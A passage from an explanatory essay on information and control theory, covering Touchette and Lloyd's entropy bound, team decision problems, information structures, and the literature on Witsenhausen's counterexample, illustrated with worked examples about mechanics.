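Suppose the machine is equally likely to be odd or even, so its entropy is 1 bit, and the mechanic can only leave its parity alone or switch it. Neither action reduces entropy by itself, so M = 0. If he sees the parity exactly, he switches odd to even and removes the whole bit. If he relies on the faulty lamp and switches after every red light, the machine ends up odd whenever the lamp was wrong, which is 20 per cent of the time. The entropy then falls from 1 bit to 0.722. The reduction of 0.278 bits equals the lamp's information about the state, so the bound holds with equality.

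Acting on information can also do harm. If the machine starts out even nine times in ten, its initial entropy is 0.469 bits. The lamp supplies 0.105 bits, but following it would raise the entropy to 0.722 bits, so the mechanic would do better to leave the machine alone.

A controller can also waste information by overreacting. In an example from Touchette and Lloyd, a controller measures a position with some noise and moves the system back by the full reading. If the position and the noise are normally distributed with equal variances, the reading carries half a bit about the position. But after the move, the remaining error is as large as the noise, so the entropy doesn't fall. Moving back by half the reading halves the variance, which lowers the entropy by half a bit.

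The threshold for stability also follows from the bound. On the sloping rail, every fixed move stretches the uncertainty by a factor of g, so open-loop control raises the entropy by at least log₂ g bits a day. To keep the entropy from rising, the controller needs at least that many bits of information a day. Touchette and Lloyd apply the same reasoning to the logistic map, xₙ₊₁ = rxₙ(1 − xₙ), a standard example of chaos. In their later simulation, r is 3.7825 and the aim is to hold x near 0.736, where it would stay if undisturbed. Small errors there grow by a factor of about 1.78 per step, so the controller needs at least 0.83 bits per step. The simulated controller held the system near this point from step 50 to step 150 by adjusting r slightly in response to x, and the chaos returned as soon as the control stopped.

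The original bound covers only one action, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes. For control over many steps, Touchette and Lloyd condition every term on the controller's earlier actions. The information term becomes I(Sₜ; Aₜ | earlier actions), which closely resembles the term for one step in directed information.

### Do bits of control imply a model?

If a controller reduces entropy by more than M, its actions must carry at least as much information about the state as the excess over M. The bound therefore supports part of the claim that optimising a system requires a model of it, with one bit of modelling for each bit of optimisation. Conant and Ashby's theorem applies only to the best regulators, while this bound applies to any controller, including a poor one.

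But M can be so large that the bound requires no information. Suppose the mechanic can also scrap the machine, which leaves it in the same useless condition whatever its state was. Scrapping it removes all 2 bits of entropy without any information, so M is 2. The bound then allows a mechanic to restore the machine to working order every time without knowing anything about its state, even if he actually has to look.

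Replacing entropy with expected utility doesn't solve the problem. If the open-loop controller may again choose its initial distribution, it can start in the state and take the action that together give the largest gain in utility. No controller can gain more than that on average, so the bound holds without the information term and doesn't show how much information a controller needs. A useful comparison has to keep the actual distribution of states, as R(D) does. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis to convex cost functions.

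Even where the bound does require information, it requires only that actions and states be correlated. As with the merging condition, a mechanic who acts from a card can meet this requirement as well as one who calculates posteriors. **A bound on bits limits how much information reaches the actions, but it doesn't determine how the controller organises that information**, or whether the controller contains anything we would ordinarily call a model.

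## What changes when several people decide on different information?

A team is a group of decision-makers who share one loss function but have different observations. They agree on their decision rules in advance, and each member then acts on their own observations. Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, credit Jacob Marschak with formulating the problem in the 1950s. No member has a reason to mislead another, so the difficulties come only from the differences in what they know.

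Suppose a part is out of position by S, and two mechanics can each move it by turning a screw. If they move it by A₁ and A₂, the loss is

(A₁ + A₂ − S)² + A₁² + A₂².

The first term is the remaining error, and the other two are wear on the screws. Each mechanic has his own gauge, with readings X₁ = S + V₁ and X₂ = S + V₂, and the mechanics cannot talk to each other. S, V₁ and V₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

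If both knew S, each would move the part by S/3. The first mechanic's best estimate of S is X₁/2, so if he treated it as certain he would move the part by X₁/6, which is too little. With a reading of 3, he estimates S as 1.5, moves the part by 0.5 and counts on his colleague to do the same. But his colleague's reading will be 1.5 on average, which under the same rule leads to an average move of only 0.25, so the first mechanic should move the part further.

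To find the best rule, we set the derivative of the expected loss with respect to A₁ to zero:

2A₁ + E[A₂ | X₁] = E[S | X₁].

If both use the rule A = kX, then E[A₂ | X₁] = kX₁/2, and the condition becomes 2k + k/2 = ½, so k = 0.2. **Each mechanic should therefore move the part by 0.2 times his reading, rather than by a sixth of it.** The expected loss for any k is 10k² − 4k + 1, which gives the second and third rows below.

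| What the mechanics do | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Estimate S and treat the estimate as certain (X/6) | 0.611 |
| Allow for what the colleague will do (0.2X) | 0.600 |
| Share their readings before acting | 0.556 |

### When nobody can improve alone

The condition on the derivative ensures only that neither mechanic can do better by changing his own rule. Rules with this property are called person-by-person optimal, and a team can have such rules and still do badly. For example, two workers have to lift a shelf to a height of 1. If they raise its ends to A₁ and A₂, the loss is 2|A₁ − A₂| + |A₁ + A₂ − 2|. With the shelf on the floor, the loss is 2. If one worker alone lifts his end by a small amount t, the second term falls by t but the tilt adds 2t, so neither gains by lifting alone. Lifting both ends to 1 would bring the loss to 0. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized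 stochastic control*, note that a person-by-person optimum can be arbitrarily worse than the best the team could do.

Radner proved in 1962 that this cannot happen if the loss is a convex and differentiable function of the actions and no action affects anyone's observation. Suppose that, given each member's observation, the expected derivative of the loss with respect to his own action is zero. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so replacing the actions Aᵢ with any others A′ᵢ changes the loss by at least

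Σᵢ (∂ℓ/∂Aᵢ) × (A′ᵢ − Aᵢ).

Given member i's observation, his change of action is fixed and the derivative averages to zero. Every term in the sum therefore averages to zero, and no other rules can have a lower expected loss. The theorem doesn't apply to the shelf because its loss has corners. If we square both differences, a small tilt adds only 2t² to the loss while the second term falls by about 4t, so each worker would start to lift.

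Radner also assumed that expected losses stay finite near the solution. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) calls this assumption restrictive and describes how Krainak and colleagues relaxed it. For piecewise linear losses, like the shelf's, *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* shows by example how a linear program can find the best rules for the whole team at once.

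If the loss is quadratic and the observations are normal, the best rules are linear. When a mechanic's colleague uses a linear rule, the mechanic's best response is also linear, so we can find the best linear rules by solving linear equations for their coefficients. Radner's theorem guarantees that no nonlinear rules do better. *Multi-Objective Linear Quadratic Team Optimization* (2012) gives another proof. In our example, the best linear rules make 2A₁ + A₂ − S uncorrelated with X₁. Because these variables are normal, they are also independent, so adding any other function of X₁ to the rule would not help.

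Most team problems are harder to solve. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general problem is NP-hard. With ten possible observations and two actions, for example, each member has 1,024 rules to choose from, so a team of two has over a million pairs of rules to compare.

### What a member has to know about his colleagues

A single decision-maker needs only the posterior over the state to make any decision. Suppose the first mechanic also learns V₂, the error in his colleague's gauge. V₂ is independent of S and X₁, so his posterior over S does not change. Blackwell's order therefore ranks X₁ and (X₁, V₂) equally for someone deciding alone about S.

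But V₂ helps him predict what his colleague will do. He now expects his colleague's reading to be X₁/2 + V₂. If the colleague keeps to 0.2X₂, the first mechanic's best action becomes

A₁ = 0.2X₁ − 0.1V₂,

and the expected loss falls from 0.6 to 0.58. If the two redesign their rules together, with A₁ = (5X₁ − 3V₂)/26 and A₂ = 3X₂/13, it falls to 0.577. **In a team, a posterior over the state alone is therefore not sufficient.**

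For each team member, the joint posterior over the state and his colleagues' observations is a sufficient statistic. If two of his observations lead to the same joint posterior, each of his actions has the same expected loss after either one, whatever rules his colleagues follow, so he can treat the two observations as one.

The joint posterior can still contain more than the team needs. Suppose both mechanics hear the result of a coin toss that has nothing to do with the part. Each would have to keep the result as part of his joint posterior, because his colleague heard it too. Yet both could ignore it and always use the better of two pairs of rules, the pair for heads or the pair for tails. What one member may discard depends on what the others discard, so a definition of sufficiency for teams has to cover all their notes together.

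Wu and Lall (2014), in *Sufficient statistics for multi-agent decision problems*, define sufficient statistics for a team so that its members can decide as well from the statistics as from their full information. When the team has only one member, the definition reduces to the usual one, based on the posterior. Lemon and Lall later defined a weaker version. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, this weaker condition is also necessary if the same statistics have to be optimal for every loss function.

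### Who knows what, and when

When team members act one after another, one member's action can affect what another sees later. The information structure then largely determines whether anyone can find the best decision rules.

| Structure | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static | No action affects anyone's observation | Two mechanics read their gauges, then turn their screws |
| Classical | Each later decision-maker knows everything the earlier ones knew | One mechanic looks after a machine for months and forgets nothing |
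| Partially nested | Anyone whose observation depends on a colleague's action knows what that colleague knew | A foreman sets the pressure for two machines and passes on his readings to both mechanics, who don't see each other's gauges |
| Nonclassical | Someone's observation depends on a colleague's action, but he does not know what the colleague knew | An evening mechanic sees only where the morning mechanic left the part |

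Radner's theorem applies to many static teams. A team with a classical information structure is equivalent to one controller with perfect memory, so it can use the belief state and work backwards from the last day.

Ho and Chu introduced the third class and showed how to reduce it to the first. Suppose the foreman sees X₁ and changes the pressure by A₁, and a mechanic then sees both X₁ and a gauge reading S + A₁ + V₂. The team agreed on the foreman's rule in advance, so the mechanic can work out A₁ from X₁ and subtract it, leaving S + V₂, which doesn't depend on anyone's action. Doing the same for every member turns the problem into a static one with the same achievable losses. If the loss is quadratic and the random variables are normal, the best rules are therefore linear, and this doesn't require the two mechanics under the foreman to communicate with each other.

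The reduction also allows some delay in communication, as long as each controller gets the information another acted on no later than that action affects its own system. In another of Ho and Chu's examples, two controllers run connected systems, and each gets the other's readings one step late. This is soon enough because an action in one system also takes a step to affect the other. If a third system is connected only to the second, its readings can reach the first controller two steps late.

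In a nonclassical structure, the evening mechanic can't subtract the effect of the morning mechanic's action from his own observation, because he doesn't know the reading it was based on. What he can infer from his observation then depends on the morning mechanic's rule, and Ho and Chu note that the expected loss may no longer be convex in that rule, even if the loss is quadratic in the actions. In Witsenhausen's counterexample, which has such a structure, a nonlinear rule beats every linear one.

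*General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2025) describes how Witsenhausen later rewrote a class of such problems as static ones. We pretend that the probabilities of the observations don't depend on what anyone does, and correct for this by multiplying the loss by the ratio of the true probabilities to the assumed ones. But the ratio depends on the actions, so the corrected loss is generally not convex and Radner's theorem does not apply.

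Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues prove in *On the Existence of Optimal Policies for a Class of Static and Sequential Dynamic Teams* (2014) that optimal rules exist for a large class of nonclassical problems with quadratic loss and normal variables, but a proof of existence doesn't necessarily provide a way to find them. For teams that settle for the best linear rules and share part of their records, *Sufficient statistics for linear control strategies in decentralized systems with partial history* (2014) identifies fixed-size summaries that are enough for these rules.

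### Planning from what everyone knows

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) gives a more general method for teams that share some information. Each member's information is divided into a common part, which everyone knows, and a local part. The method then uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only the common part. Since the best actions depend on local information, the coordinator gives each member a prescription rather than choosing the action directly. A prescription is a function from local information to actions, such as "make repair A if your light is green and repair B if it is red".

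Each member knows the common information and the plan, so he can work out his own prescription without a real coordinator. The imaginary coordinator is a single decision-maker with a perfect memory, so the methods for a single controller apply to him. His belief state is the joint posterior over the current state and everyone's local information, given the common information.

Mahajan and Mannan illustrate the method with two devices that transmit on one channel. In a simpler version, two mechanics share a crane. Each independently has a job for it with probability 0.4 and knows only about his own job. If only one claims the crane, he finishes his job that day, but if both claim it, neither can use it. Both see who claimed it.

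With one day left, each should claim the crane if they have a job. They then finish 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 jobs on average, compared with 0.4 if only one of them may claim it. With two days left and no new jobs, they should take turns, which finishes every job, or 0.8 on average. If both could claim it on the first day, they would average 0.64, because when both had jobs they would clash and have time to finish only one on the second day.

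What the mechanics learn from a quiet day depends on the prescriptions. If both were supposed to claim the crane when they had a job, they now know that neither has one. If it was the first mechanic's turn, they learn nothing new about whether the second has a job. A single controller's posterior given his record, by contrast, is the same under every policy. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) shows that this is also true of a manager who saw the whole team's data. But a member who sees only part of the data has to know his colleagues' rules to interpret it.

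The method replaces a choice of actions with a choice of functions, of which there can be many. Suppose two mechanics must each choose repair A or B, and each has seen three lamp readings that the other has not. There are eight possible colour sequences, so each mechanic has 2⁸ = 256 prescriptions and the coordinator has 65,536 pairs to compare. If the order of the colours doesn't matter and each mechanic keeps only the number of green lights, each has 2⁴ = 16 prescriptions and the coordinator has 256 pairs. Discarding useless local details therefore saves much more work than it would for one person.

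The method works best when local information stays limited in size, for example because members share everything after a fixed delay or at regular intervals. If they never share anything, their local records keep growing, and the coordinator has to choose instructions for every possible record.

### Comparing information for a team

To compare sources of information for a team, we also need to know how the members' observations are related. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be in an even or an odd state, and two mechanics look either at the same faulty lamp or at separate lamps whose errors are independent. Each lamp is right with probability 0.8, so each mechanic has the same information about the state in both cases, but the value to the team differs.

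| Decision | Same lamp | Separate lamps |
|---|---|---|
| A repair earns 1 if both mechanics choose it and it is right | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| A bet wins 1 in an even state and loses 4 in an odd one, and they place it only if both agree | 0 | 0.24 |

Sharing one lamp is better for the repair because both mechanics see the same signal and can coordinate their actions. For the bet, separate lamps are better because two green lights are stronger evidence than one, and requiring both mechanics to agree combines that evidence without any communication.

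Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010) extend Blackwell's comparison to games whose players have different information in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*. One information structure is at least as good as another if the best payoff it allows is at least as high in every game where the players have a common interest. They characterise this ordering by random maps that turn the observations of one structure into those of the other. How much the players can communicate depends on the solution concept.

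For a team whose members can't communicate after they observe, **the better information structure must be able to reproduce the other when each member garbles only their own observation**. The members may coordinate their garblings with a coin toss that they all see. As with a single person, this condition is enough because the team can imitate the other structure. The shared coin toss gives the team no advantage, since at least one of its results must lead to an expected loss no higher than the average.

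The converse follows from the same separating-hyperplane argument as Blackwell's theorem. The argument works here because the team can use shared coin tosses, so the set of joint action probabilities it can reach is convex.

A single person who sees two separate lamps can imitate someone with one lamp by ignoring the other. Two mechanics who each see a separate lamp can't imitate a pair who share one, because they would both have to act on the same reading and each sees only their own. Nor can a pair who share a lamp imitate a pair with separate lamps, because garbling the same reading twice doesn't give independent evidence about the state.

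### When interests differ

Extra information never harms a team that chooses its rules well, because the members can agree to ignore it. People whose interests differ may not keep such an agreement.

Suppose two mechanics each own a machine and have wealth of 100, and each one's utility is the square root of his wealth. Exactly one of the machines will break down, with equal probability, and the repair costs its owner 64. Without insurance, each has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8. If they agree beforehand to split the bill, each ends up with 68 and a utility of about 8.25. But if both learn which machine will break before they can sign the agreement, the owner of the other machine refuses to sign. Each one's expected utility before the news arrives is then only 8, so at that point both would prefer not to find out.

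The outcome depends on what each person knows about the other's information. If only the first mechanic learned which machine would break, and his colleague suspected nothing, he would sign only when the machine was his own, and his expected utility would rise to ½ × 8.25 + ½ × 10 = 9.12. But if his colleague knew that he had found out, the colleague would refuse an offer to sign, because it would show that the first mechanic's machine was about to break. The first mechanic would then be worse off than if he had learned nothing, because he could not prove that he would ignore what he knew.

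Ho and Chu's reduction of partially nested structures can also fail when interests compete, because it depends on working out a colleague's action from what he knew. They point out that an opponent may choose at random to avoid being predictable, and then knowing everything he knew is not enough to tell what he did.

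## What does Witsenhausen's counterexample show?

If the dynamics are linear, the loss is quadratic and the noise is normal, linear rules are optimal for a single controller with perfect memory and for a partially nested team. Witsenhausen (1968) showed in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* that linear rules need not be optimal for other teams. His problem has only two decisions, yet nobody has found its exact solution for the parameter values researchers usually study.

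A part starts at position S₀ on a rail, where S₀ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The morning mechanic sees S₀ exactly and moves the part by A₁, to S₁ = S₀ + A₁. The evening mechanic reads X = S₁ + V from a gauge whose error V is normal with variance 1, and moves the part back by A₂. The loss is

k²A₁² + (S₁ − A₂)².

The morning mechanic knows where the part is but is penalized for moving it, while the evening mechanic can move it without penalty but has to estimate its position. The evening mechanic's best move is the mean of his posterior for S₁, so only the morning mechanic's rule remains to be chosen.

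The information structure is nonclassical because the evening reading depends on A₁, but the evening mechanic does not know S₀. If he knew S₀, he could work out S₁ from the rule they had agreed on. The morning mechanic could then leave the part alone, and the loss would be zero.

### A rule with two levels

Most studies use k = 0.2 and σ = 5. Suppose first that the morning rule is linear, S₁ = αS₀. The expected loss is then

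(1 − α)² + 25α² / (1 + 25α²).

The first term is the penalty for moving the part, and the second is the evening mechanic's squared error. The lowest loss, 0.96, occurs at both α = 0.958, where the morning mechanic barely moves the part, and α = 0.042, where he moves it almost to 0. Such ties occur whenever kσ = 1 and k is below ½. Zhu and Başar (2026) solve this case exactly in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*. The rule halfway between the two, α = ½, has a loss of 1.11. A convex loss could not be higher halfway between two equally good rules, so this loss is not convex and Radner's theorem does not apply.

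Witsenhausen's alternative is to move the part to +5 if it starts on the positive side and to −5 if it starts on the negative side. The average distance of the part from 0 is 5√(2/π), or about 3.99, so the expected cost of moving it is

0.04 × (25 − 2 × 5 × 3.99 + 25) = 2 − 2√(2/π) ≈ 0.404.

The evening mechanic then only has to tell +5 from −5 with a gauge whose typical error is 1, so he is almost never wrong.

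| Morning rule | Cost of moving | Evening error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the part where it is | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Linear, α = 0.958 | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Linear, α = 0.042 | 0.918 | 0.042 | 0.960 |
| Move to +5 or −5 | 0.404 | 0.00002 | 0.404 |
| Move to +4 or −4 | 0.363 | 0.002 | 0.365 |

When σ = 1/k, the best linear loss is 1 − k², which approaches 1 as k approaches 0, but moving the part to +σ or −σ still gives a loss of about 0.404.

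### Signalling through the action

The morning mechanic's action changes the part's position and also what the evening mechanic can learn about it. Control theorists call the second effect signalling. If the gauge reads 3, the evening mechanic should move the part back by 2.87 under the linear rule with α = 0.958, but by 5 under the two-level rule.

The morning rule also determines how much of the reading he has to keep. Suppose he writes down only whether the reading was positive. Under the two-level rule, his expected squared error rises from about 0.00002 to 0.00003. Under the linear rule, it rises from 0.96 to about 9. In the earlier sections we could take the experiment as given and ask which details of an observation to keep. **Here the answer depends on the morning rule, so nobody can settle what to keep before choosing how to act.**

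The evening mechanic also does better with fewer bits. His reading carries 2.29 bits about the part's position under the linear rule and almost exactly 1 bit under the two-level rule, but his error is far smaller under the two-level rule because it makes the position easier to describe. *Continuous Random Variable Estimation is not Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample* (2021) also explains the counterexample by comparing the mutual information and estimation error of normal and binary positions.

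Linear rules can be optimal even under a nonclassical structure. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, describe a result of Bansal and Başar that linear rules are optimal in a related family of problems if the loss contains no product of the two decisions. For example, suppose the evening mechanic has to estimate where the part started, so that his loss is (S₀ − A₂)². If S₁ has mean square P, his gauge can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + P) bits. The rate-distortion function for a normal variable then implies that his mean squared error is at least σ² / (1 + P). A linear morning rule reaches this limit, and no other rule with the same P has a smaller loss from moving the part. In Witsenhausen's problem, by contrast, the evening mechanic has to estimate the position his colleague chose, and his colleague can choose one that is easy to estimate.

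### Rearranging a distribution

In 2011, Wu and Verdú rewrote the problem as a choice of one probability distribution. Let P be the normal distribution of starting positions and Q the distribution of positions after the morning move. As Lu and Li state the result, the lowest possible loss is

min over Q of k² W²(P, Q) + mmse(Q).

Here W² is the smallest mean squared distance over which the morning mechanic can move parts to turn P into Q, and mmse(Q) is the evening mechanic's smallest mean squared error when positions follow Q. Optimal transport theory studies W². On a line, the rearrangement that achieves W² keeps the parts in order. For example, sending the positive half to +5 and the negative half to −5 adds 0.404 to the objective, while sending each half to the opposite side adds 3.60.

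This form shows why the problem is difficult. Like the smallest expected losses in earlier sections, mmse(Q) is concave in the probabilities, while the cost of moving is convex. Their sum can have many local minima, and a search may stop at any of them.

According to *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016), the transport view also shows that the best morning rule is strictly increasing and that its inverse is analytic, a kind of smooth function. A rule made of straight pieces therefore cannot be exactly optimal, although one that is nearly made of straight pieces could be.

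### From 0.404 to 0.167

Using more than two levels shortens the morning moves. Lee, Lau and Ho (2001) searched over morning rules that rise in steps, varying the level of each step and where it begins. They found the lowest loss with seven steps, at 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9. Neighbouring levels are far enough apart that the gauge's error exceeds half the gap only about once in 900 readings. In the same year, Baglietto, Parisini and Zoppoli represented the rules with neural networks with one hidden layer and reached a loss of 0.1735.

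Lee and colleagues also found that slightly sloping steps do better than flat ones. When they divided each of the seven steps into smaller segments, moving the part cost 0.132 and the evening error was 0.035, for a total of 0.1673. A short calculation explains why a slope helps. Suppose the evening mechanic will conclude that the part is at level c. For a part that starts at s, the morning mechanic then wants the x that minimises k²(x − s)² + (x − c)², which is

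x = (k²s + c) / (1 + k²).

The step therefore has a slope of k² / (1 + k²), or about 0.04 when k = 0.2. Giving the steps of the two-level rule this slope lowers its loss from 0.404 to 0.389.

Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering (2025), in *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample*, note that earlier numerical solutions had steeper steps when movement was penalised more heavily. The slope was near 1 when k² was 10 and small when k² was 0.1. The formula gives slopes of 0.91 and 0.09 for these values. Zhao and colleagues interpret the sloping steps as a combination of two simpler rules. One moves the part to fixed positions, and the other moves it by fixed distances, which leaves a slope of exactly 1.

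Later searches have made only small improvements. *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012) borrows a method for sending measurements over noisy channels, which improves each rule in turn while keeping the other fixed. Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose used deterministic annealing, which starts with a smoothed version of the problem and gradually removes the smoothing. Telsang and colleagues solved two equations that any optimal pair of rules must satisfy. Using the levels Lee and colleagues found, they reported a loss of 0.16693.

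That figure is not a clear improvement on 0.1673. Telsang and colleagues estimated losses from 600,000 random samples, and the same method gave 0.4035 for the two-level rule, whose exact loss is 0.4042, so the sampling error is about as large as the supposed gain. Their approximation is also imprecise, because the levels that solved their approximate equations almost perfectly gave a higher loss, 0.1713. They found seven steps, as Lee and colleagues had, but their approximation used seven points, so this only weakly confirms that seven is the best number.

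### How hard is the problem?

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1986 that a discrete version of the problem, in which positions and errors are whole numbers within a limited range, is NP-complete. No known method therefore solves every case quickly. *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (2019) is about how hard it is to find even approximately optimal rules for this version.

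These results concern methods that must work for any distribution of positions and errors. Witsenhausen's own problem has normal distributions and only two parameters, so it could still have a simple solution. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) proves that if we round the observations finely enough, solving the resulting finite problem gives a loss within any chosen margin of the lowest possible. But the finite problem may take a computer far too long to solve.

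With discrete errors, an optimal rule may not exist. Suppose the part starts at −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the gauge's error is also −1 or +1. If the morning mechanic does nothing, a reading of 0 is ambiguous. If he moves the part from +1 to 1 + ε, the possible readings are −2, 0, ε and 2 + ε, and each one identifies the position. This works for any small ε above 0, and a smaller ε gives a smaller loss, but at ε = 0 the ambiguity returns. The team can therefore bring its loss as close to zero as it likes without reaching it. *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* cites another discrete variant with no optimal solution. Normal errors rule this out because they hide very small signals, and Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair of rules exists in his problem.

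It is easier to find rules that are within a fixed factor of the optimum. Grover, Park and Sahai (2010), in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, study a version in which the mechanics handle several independent parts together. The morning mechanic treats the positions as one point in a space with one dimension per part, and moves that point to the nearest point of a regular lattice. The evening mechanic finds the lattice point closest to his readings. With one part, this is Witsenhausen's problem and the lattice is a row of evenly spaced levels.

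Earlier work had shown that rules of this kind stay within a constant factor of the lowest loss, for all values of k and σ, as the number of parts grows without limit. Grover and colleagues derived a lower bound on the loss for any finite number of parts. According to Lu and Li, comparing this bound with the losses of such rules determines the lowest loss to within a constant factor.

Linear rules have no such guarantee. One example in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* has levels 9.92 apart, a cost of about 0.0008 for moving the part and an evening error of about 0.00007. These figures match k = 0.01. If starting positions are spread over hundreds of units, the best linear rule has a cost of almost 1, over a thousand times the total in that example. Mitter and Sahai showed that this ratio can be arbitrarily large.

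### When is a linear rule optimal?

Witsenhausen proved only that nonlinear rules are better for some values of k and σ. Lu and Li claim to have found exactly which ones. Their boundary is

k* = (2 − q)√(1 − q²), where q lies between 0 and 1 and solves σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1.

A linear rule is optimal if k is at least k*, and only nonlinear rules are optimal if k is below k*. If σ is ½ or less, k* is zero, so a linear rule is always optimal.

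| σ | k* |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 1.98 |
| No limit | 2 |

The usual case, with k = 0.2 and σ = 5, lies far below the boundary. Above the boundary, a linear rule may barely move the part. With k = 2 and σ = 5, for example, the morning mechanic moves it less than 0.04 per cent of the way to 0.

The proof has two halves. Lu and Li first change the morning rule only for parts that start very far from 0, which gives a condition that any linear optimum must meet. They then use the transport form to compare a normal distribution of final positions with every other distribution, which gives a condition that guarantees a linear optimum. The two conditions are the same.

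Lu and Li also searched for better rules at 192 combinations of k and σ. They found 39 improvements on the best linear loss, all below the boundary. The result agrees with the theorem but is much weaker evidence than the proof, since a search can miss small improvements. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

If the theorem is correct, Telsang and colleagues were wrong to report in 2025 that linear rules are optimal for k = 1 with σ = 1 and with σ = 5, because both cases lie below the boundary. Their evidence is that their equations led to linear rules with almost the same loss as the best linear pair. But the equations require only that each rule be optimal given the other (person-by-person optimality), and the best linear pair always satisfies them, even where a nonlinear pair is better.

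They also claim to prove that the equations have a single solution. That can't be right for k = 0.2 and σ = 5, where the two tied linear pairs and the optimal nonlinear pair all solve the equations. Part of the proof divides a measure of distance by a constant to turn the equations into a contraction, a mapping that brings any two candidate solutions closer together. This doesn't work, because the division scales the distances before and after the mapping by the same factor.

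By contrast, Zhao and colleagues conclude that linear rules are not optimal for any value of k when σ² = 10. Under Lu and Li's formula, a linear rule is optimal there once k reaches 1.95. Zhao and colleagues' argument for high k uses rules that move the part by fixed distances towards 0. They prove that, as movement begins, both these rules and linear rules reduce the evening error infinitely fast per unit of squared movement. But two rules can share this property and still differ in how much they save.

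The rules can be compared directly when k is high and all movements are small. Suppose the morning mechanic moves the part by −εh(S₀), where h has a mean square of 1. The evening mechanic's rule was already optimal, so his adjustments to it have no first-order effect, and the evening error falls roughly in proportion to ε × E[h(S₀)S₀]. For a given ε, this reduction is largest when h is proportional to S₀, which is the linear rule. Moving every part the same distance towards 0 achieves √(2/π), or 80 per cent, of that reduction. Once each rule uses its own best ε, the fixed-distance rule saves only 64 per cent as much as the linear one. Allowing several distances raises this share but never to 100 per cent, so for any fixed number of distances the linear rule is better once k is high enough. This supports Lu and Li against Zhao and colleagues, but it does not confirm exactly where the boundary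 lies.

### Is there a formula for the optimum?

Below the boundary, nobody knows an exact optimal rule or its exact loss. Lu and Li argue that no ordinary formula can describe one. They consider "tame" functions, which include those built from finitely many polynomials, roots and exponentials. If a tame morning rule grows no faster than linearly, the ratio S₁/S₀ approaches a limit as S₀ goes to infinity, but they prove that under an optimal rule this ratio keeps moving between two different limits.

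The theorem rules out an exact solution by any finite number of straight pieces, or by a neural network of fixed size with the usual smooth units. It doesn't show that these do badly, because the argument concerns starting positions arbitrarily far from 0, and a part starts more than five standard deviations away less than once in a million. A rule that is wrong only there can have a loss very close to the optimum.

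In another unreviewed preprint from 2026, Zhu studies how the loss responds to small changes in the morning rule. Lu and Li report that Zhu determines when a linear rule is stable against such changes. This stability cannot show that a linear rule is optimal, because a very different rule, such as the two-level rule, may have a lower loss.

### Longer chains

In a third unreviewed preprint, Zhu and Başar extend the problem to a chain of mechanics. The first sees the starting position exactly. Each later one sees only a noisy reading of where his predecessor left the part, and knows none of the earlier readings. A mechanic in the middle therefore has to interpret his predecessor's signal and send a new one with the same movement.

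They find the exact lowest loss for the case where every mechanic except the last has to use a linear rule. All positions are then normal with mean 0, so the variance of the part's position is enough to describe the effect of all the earlier rules. The team can plan backwards from the last mechanic by tracking only this variance. In the best linear plan, no mechanic in the middle moves the part back by more than his own best estimate of its distance from 0.

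Even these restricted problems can have several local minima. In a numerical example with three mechanics, Zhu and Başar found three minima, and the best one changed abruptly at two values of the starting variance. They also proved that if only the first movements and the final error count towards the loss, linear signalling barely helps when the starting variance is very high. The team then does about as well if everyone but the last mechanic leaves the part alone.

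When the rules are nonlinear, the variance of the part's position no longer determines the evening mechanic's error. In the usual two-person case, the variance is 25 whether the morning mechanic leaves the part alone or moves it to +5 or −5, but moving it reduces the evening mechanic's squared error from 0.96 to 0.00002.
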